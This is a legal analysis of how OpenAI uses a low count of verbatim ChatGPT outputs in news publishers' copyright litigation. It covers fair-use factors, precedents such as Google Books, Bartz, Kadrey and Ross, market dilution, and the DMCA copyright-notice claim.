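PPC Land reports that the pending sanctions motion is also why the publishers asked for summary judgment on outputs against Microsoft but not OpenAI. As long as OpenAI can cite the 24 instances, it can dispute how often ChatGPT copies articles, and a dispute over an important fact prevents summary judgment. The sanctions would stop OpenAI from making that argument. The motion is directed only at OpenAI, so the publishers had no reason to wait before using Microsoft's Copilot logs against Microsoft.

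OpenAI did not ask for a separate ruling on ChatGPT's answers either. PPC Land reports that OpenAI wants Stein to rule that pretraining and web browsing are fair use, that publishers who had not blocked its browsing tool had implicitly licensed the copies, and that it did not unlawfully remove copyright notices. OpenAI uses the count of 24 to support its argument about pretraining. Without the count, it could still cite its extraction tests, but it would have no figure from ordinary use.

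No ruling on the July motion was public by early December 2026. In March, Wang had held off on an earlier request for sanctions, Bloomberg Law reported, and she deferred the question again in her April order.

PPC Land's account of the September filings mentions no attempt to exclude the experts who counted the matches. Either side could try under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and a reliable method. The publishers could question whether OpenAI's expert accounted for masked names or the replaced conversations. But their own experts worked from the same masked logs and, by OpenAI's account, found similarly low rates, so the publishers would have difficulty calling his method unreliable without casting doubt on their own.

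## How the low rate is used to argue fair use

OpenAI mainly uses the low rate to defend pretraining, the stage at which it copied articles to teach its models. Fair use is a defence, so OpenAI has the burden of proving it. Its argument runs in four steps:

1. OpenAI built its models to write new text and works to stop them from repeating old text.
2. ChatGPT's users almost never receive the wording of the publishers' articles.
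3. OpenAI therefore had a different purpose in copying the articles than the journalists had in writing them.
4. The models do not replace the articles in the market.

The count of 24 is direct evidence only of what users receive. To show what it built the models to do, OpenAI relies more on how it tests them. During pretraining, it measures how well a model predicts text kept out of the training data, and a model that had only memorised its training data would do badly. OpenAI's use of this test is good evidence that it wanted its models to learn general patterns, although a model can do well on the test and still memorise some passages.

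The low rate is weak evidence of why OpenAI copied the articles, partly because of timing. OpenAI was training GPT-3 in spring 2020 and GPT-3.5 in late 2021, but the earliest conversations in the sample date from December 2022. The rate also reflects safeguards that OpenAI added after pretraining, and a company could add safeguards for a different reason than it had for copying, such as fear of a lawsuit.

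### Where the count enters the four factors

| Factor | OpenAI's argument | What the low rate adds | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training extracts facts and patterns of language | The public does not get the copied text through ChatGPT | Why OpenAI wanted the articles |
| Nature of the work | The articles are published and mostly factual | Nothing | The articles themselves |
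| Amount | Training needs whole texts, but readers see little of them | Readers rarely see exact wording | Why training needs whole articles |
| Market effect | ChatGPT is no substitute for the articles' protected wording | Few people could have used exact copies as a substitute | The effect of summaries and answers on readership, sales and licences |

In arguing that the purpose of its copying favors fair use, OpenAI cites *Romanova v. Amilus*, a 2025 decision of the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Stein. That court approved of copying that provides a valuable public service "without allowing public access to the copy". The low rate helps OpenAI argue that its copying fits this description. In this part of its memorandum, OpenAI quotes the rates from the publishers' experts and omits its own count of 24, probably because the publishers would find it harder to dispute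 their own experts.

PayAuthors reports that the publishers, in their opposition of 23 October, counter that training on articles has the same purpose as publishing them, which is to deliver news to readers. They also rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, under which a copier may need to justify taking a particular work. The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft cannot do so because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise.

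In *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, Kint (2026) points to another of the publishers' allegations, that OpenAI's WebText scraper favoured pages that people had selected for quality. Kint runs a trade association for publishers, so he has an interest in the outcome. If the allegation is true, it suggests that OpenAI valued good writing as well as quantity. OpenAI says it collected a broad mix of text without targeting news. The low rate cannot settle this disagreement, because a company can want well-written articles in its training data and still stop its models from repeating them.

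According to PayAuthors, OpenAI replied in its own October brief that the publishers confuse pretraining with web browsing, the feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current events. This is a fair objection to the claim that pretraining delivers the news.

### Google Books and the text that reaches the public

OpenAI relies most heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2015. Google had scanned millions of books without permission and let people search them. A search displayed up to three snippets from a book, each three lines long. The court held that both the scanning and the snippets were fair use.

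On the third factor, the court said that the amount Google copied mattered less than the amount it made accessible to people who might use it in place of the book. A count of outputs can therefore help defend copying done before there were any outputs. OpenAI argues that even if it copied entire articles, almost none of their text reaches readers.

The low rate also helps OpenAI distinguish two cases in which the Second Circuit rejected fair use. TVEyes let its customers watch an unlimited number of clips from Fox News broadcasts, and the Internet Archive let people read whole books for free. The 20 million conversations do not show ChatGPT providing comparable access to copyrighted works.

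The Google Books court asked how much of a book a determined person could obtain, not how often people received copied text. Google displayed exact wording deliberately, and a successful search normally produced some. Extraction tests measure how much text a person could obtain more directly than logs do. The log count is more relevant to the court's discussion of the fourth factor, where it asked whether the copying led to "widespread revelation" of significant portions of a book.

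### Comparing 4.4% with 16%

OpenAI bases its main numerical comparison with *Google Books* on the extraction tests. The publishers' experts extracted, on average, less than 4.4% of each article from which they got any text, while the plaintiffs' researchers in the earlier case could piece together up to 16% of a book from snippets. OpenAI says the amount in its own case is "on average substantially lower".

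The 4.4% is an average, so it isn't comparable to the Google Books figure of 16%, which is a maximum. If nine articles in ten yielded 3% of their text and the tenth yielded 17%, the average would be 4.4%, but a tenth of the articles would exceed the Google Books figure. That could be 28,000 articles, since the publishers' tests may have extracted text from as many as 280,000. To make a proper comparison, OpenAI would need to give the highest percentage of text extracted from any one article.

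Google also permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, so nobody could assemble a complete book however long they searched. OpenAI's filter and refusal training reduce the chance of a long copy, but they set no comparable limit on how much of each article can be copied.

The percentages are hard to compare, even if both are maximums, because books are much longer than articles. Sixteen per cent of a 100,000-word book is 16,000 words, but in scattered fragments that nobody would read for pleasure. The same share of a 600-word article is 96 words. If those were the opening paragraphs, they might tell a casual reader everything he wanted to know, though much of that would be facts, which copyright does not protect.

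The searchers in the Google Books case used the public website, while the publishers' experts used models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users do not have, a difference that favours OpenAI. The Google Books court also observed that buying a book usually costs less than the labour of assembling snippets. A newspaper subscription surely costs less than running 250 million prompts, although a user who knew which prompts worked would not need to run them all.

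OpenAI does give a maximum in its books brief. The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, and the longest unbroken passage he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.6% of the novel. That percentage is much smaller than 16%, but the same number of words would fill three 600-word newspaper articles.

### How other courts treated outputs

Two federal judges in California ruled on training with books in June 2025, and OpenAI cites both rulings. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors challenged only the copying of their books into the training process, and the judge noted that no exact copies or "infringing knockoffs" had reached the public. He called the training "spectacularly" transformative. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors' experts could not get Meta's models to repeat more than 50 words from any of their books. The judge concluded that nobody could use the models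 to read the books in any meaningful way.

Neither judge therefore had to decide how much regurgitation would be too much. The longest passage that OpenAI reports from the news logs is 43 words, compared with 50 for Meta, but the two numbers come from different kinds of evidence. Meta's is the most that experts could extract when they tried. The equivalent for OpenAI in the books cases is 1,899 words, about 38 times Meta's figure.

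*Bartz* also shows that non-infringing outputs do not protect a company from every claim about its inputs. The judge considered Anthropic's downloading of books for a "general purpose library" separately from its training, and did not excuse the downloading. PPC Land notes that Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. OpenAI says it downloaded books only for training.

According to Axios, the Times argues that the California cases do not apply because those authors did not show that AI outputs competed with their work. The Times also wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, whose precedents bind him, rather than two California trial judges.

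*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is more useful to the publishers. Ross built a legal search engine using training material that drew on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters's database Westlaw. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, according to ABA Journal. He decided the third factor, the amount used, in Ross's favour because Ross's users never saw a headnote, but he found against Ross on the purpose of its use and the effect on the market.

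The publishers argue that the copying done for training is complete regardless of what the model outputs, and Bibas's decision supports them. On appeal, Ross described its product as one that "produced only non-infringing outputs", according to the statement of issues in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. By that description, Ross's regurgitation rate was zero, lower than OpenAI's, but Bibas still rejected its fair use defense. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had sold its product as a cheaper, direct replacement for Westlaw, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*.

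The appeal went to the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the hearing on 11 June 2026 on whether Ross had built a market substitute and whether its use was transformative. The court has since ruled, though its decision does not bind Stein. OpenAI told Stein in October that its own training is distinguishable from that ruling. Lawyers usually distinguish decisions that hurt them, so the Third Circuit presumably ruled against Ross at least in part.

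OpenAI can argue that the case is different because Ross copied legal research material to build another legal research tool, while people use ChatGPT for thousands of tasks. The publishers can answer that one of those tasks is getting the news. Stein could decide between those positions without knowing how often ChatGPT repeats an article.

### Answers that replace articles without copying them

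To illustrate how a chatbot's answer can replace an article, the publishers cite Microsoft's lead counsel, quoted in MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question", while a search engine provides links. PPC Land reports that the publishers also cite Microsoft's records of how often users click through to news sites. Users clicked through to the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis at a lower rate from Copilot than from Bing, but the public copy omits the numbers.

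Another of their figures comes from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. He said that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google. The ratio shows that publishers get few visitors in return for the pages OpenAI takes, but not how many readers they lost, because many people who asked ChatGPT a question would never have visited a news site for the answer.

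OpenAI's legal answer again comes from *Google Books*. The Second Circuit imagined a student looking up the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio and finding it, 1921, in a snippet. The student no longer needs the book, so its author may lose a sale. The court held that such a loss does not count against fair use, because the author's copyright does not cover the date. It added that even losing some sales because snippets show protected text would not be enough without a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market.

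This is a strong answer for isolated facts, but a summary can take more than facts. Stein's April 2025 opinion on shared facts and ideas concerned summaries of news articles. OpenAI later argued that ChatGPT's summaries of novels were no different, according to Loeb & Loeb. Stein disagreed in October 2025 and let the book authors' claims about outputs proceed. He relied on two ChatGPT outputs about George R.R. Martin's books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025).

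A novelist invents the plot and characters, so a detailed retelling can copy protected expression without repeating a sentence. Most news reports contain less protected expression beyond their wording. A long magazine-style feature is somewhere in between, because the reporter chose and arranged its scenes for effect. If a retelling of such a feature can infringe, the logs could contain more than 24 infringing answers.

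OpenAI needs market evidence to show that readers are not leaving. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the websites of the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis. He lacked enough data to do the same for CIR and The Intercept, so he looked at their overall traffic and found no effect either. OpenAI adds that the Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025 and that Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5% that year.

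Growth by itself is weak evidence, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Kint similarly objects that company-wide traffic cannot show whether a particular use harmed a particular article. Goldfarb's study is better evidence because it follows the people who started using ChatGPT. It could still miss an effect if, for instance, those people were becoming more interested in the news for other reasons. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised the study without producing one of their own. The publishers respond that the defendants must prove there was no harm, although OpenAI points out that a copyright owner must at least identify the market it says was harmed.

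Lost licensing fees are another possible harm, one that doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT reproduces the Times's wording. PPC Land reports that the Times has licensed its work to one AI company while suing three others, so some kind of market exists. Both California judges rejected the lost-fees argument, which OpenAI calls circular because fair use requires no fee.

### Generated news and market dilution

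The publishers also argue that language models can flood the market with cheap news. Using OpenAI's published prices, they calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. Their example is Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees. This output doesn't have to copy existing articles, so the argument would apply even if the regurgitation rate were zero.

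This theory, known as market dilution, comes from *Kadrey*. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence, but he suggested that a flood of competing works could make training unfair. He also thought news might be more vulnerable to such competition than other writing. The judge in *Bartz* rejected the theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

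OpenAI says the Second Circuit's precedents rule out dilution because copyright protects authors from copies of their expression, not from competition. The precedents do support that position, but none of them involved a machine that could write a million articles using what it learned from copies of competitors' work. The dilution claim could also depend on evidence. Prism News shows that generated news is cheap to produce, but the publishers would also need to show that it takes readers or advertising from them and that OpenAI's use of their articles made this possible.

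### Whether outputs should count in judging training

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (1 September 2026) supports OpenAI on training, but would make the number of copies OpenAI's expert found, 24, almost irrelevant to that question. The government argues that training shows nothing to the public, so any legal problems with outputs should not affect "any other aspect" of the decision on training.

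In its footnotes, the government says that at most a very small fraction of outputs would reveal protected text, and that a "tiny sliver" of them could not justify a remedy that shuts down training. The count could therefore still matter when a court decides what to do about infringing answers.

The government also rejects dilution. It argues that Chhabria wrongly treats training and outputs as one continuous use. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and the government says that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway something each time she published. The comparison leaves out scale, which was central to Chhabria's concern, since Didion could not produce thousands of books a day.

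OpenAI's position falls between the two. It asks Stein to consider outputs when they show how little protected text reaches the public, and to disregard them when they compete with articles without reproducing that text. This is consistent, because both requests depend on whether outputs contain the publishers' expression, and the Second Circuit took much the same approach to snippets. The risk for OpenAI is that if Stein looks at outputs to judge the purpose of training, the publishers can also show him summaries and generated news, and argue that those reveal the purpose better than 24 short passages do.

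OpenAI concedes that a claim about a particular output needs its own infringement analysis, so a ruling that training was fair use would not settle whether any of the 24 answers infringed. The publishers would have to show that each answer took enough protected expression from an article, which may be difficult for a passage of a sentence or two. Even if they did, OpenAI could argue that the answer itself was fair use. By the same reasoning, one infringing answer would not make training as a whole an unfair use.

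On 29 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side, Rijo reports. The foundation argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If OpenAI's 24 instances exclude text from fetched pages, the count provides no evidence about reproduction of those pages.

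The next day, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that support it, including the government's. Several dispute the theory of market dilution. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that developers analyse works and do not copy them to be consumed or distributed. A low rate of verbatim output fits that description, but the group's argument concerns the purpose of training and does not depend on the rate.

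### The copyright-notice claim and the 63 obvious sources

OpenAI also uses the logs to answer a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1202(b) of the act forbids intentionally removing information such as a title, byline or copyright notice while having reasonable grounds to know that this will enable or conceal infringement. The publishers say OpenAI did this when it extracted article text from web pages for training. They argue that if the notices had remained, ChatGPT would have repeated them with the articles and users would have known who owned the text.

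OpenAI responds that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles, and that when it does, users can usually tell where the text came from. Its expert considered the source obvious in 63 of the 68 alleged regurgitations.

This is reasonable evidence that few users were misled, but liability under the statute depends on what OpenAI had grounds to know when it removed the notices. It processed the training data before the models existed, so conversations from 2023 and 2024 can only suggest what it should have expected. Also, without the notice, even a user who recognises a Times article may not know whether he may republish it.

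It is unclear why the sources were obvious. OpenAI says the publishers' experts put titles, authors' names or article text into their prompts, but that describes the experts' extraction tests. OpenAI says the 68 come from 108 million conversations. If ordinary users also pasted in parts of articles, they already had at least some of the text, and the 63 instances would be weak evidence of lost readers as well as of concealment.

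The publishers say OpenAI designed its extraction software to remove ownership information. OpenAI says it only wanted clean text, and cites *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a 2026 decision in which the Second Circuit excused a company that had removed such data from every image mainly for security and privacy. The 68 instances have no bearing on OpenAI's intent. OpenAI also argues that the claim fails if training is fair use, because there would then be no infringement to enable or conceal. That would defeat the claim as it concerns training, but a missing notice could still conceal an infringing answer from ChatGPT.

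The same court dismissed a similar claim by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet in November 2024. Hussain and Kahn (2024) explain in *Raw Story Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* that the court considered it a "remote" possibility that ChatGPT would reproduce one of the plaintiffs' articles, given how much text the training data contained. The court had no measurement of how often this happened, but OpenAI can now offer one, although it covers different publishers.

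### What the court has decided so far

The parties' final replies on summary judgment were due on 6 November, according to *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft have asked for a hearing, but PPC Land reported in September that the court had not set a date.

On its web page about the case, OpenAI says it complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a key study in the summary judgment briefs without disclosing that they had funded it. The court granted OpenAI's motion on 6 October, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.
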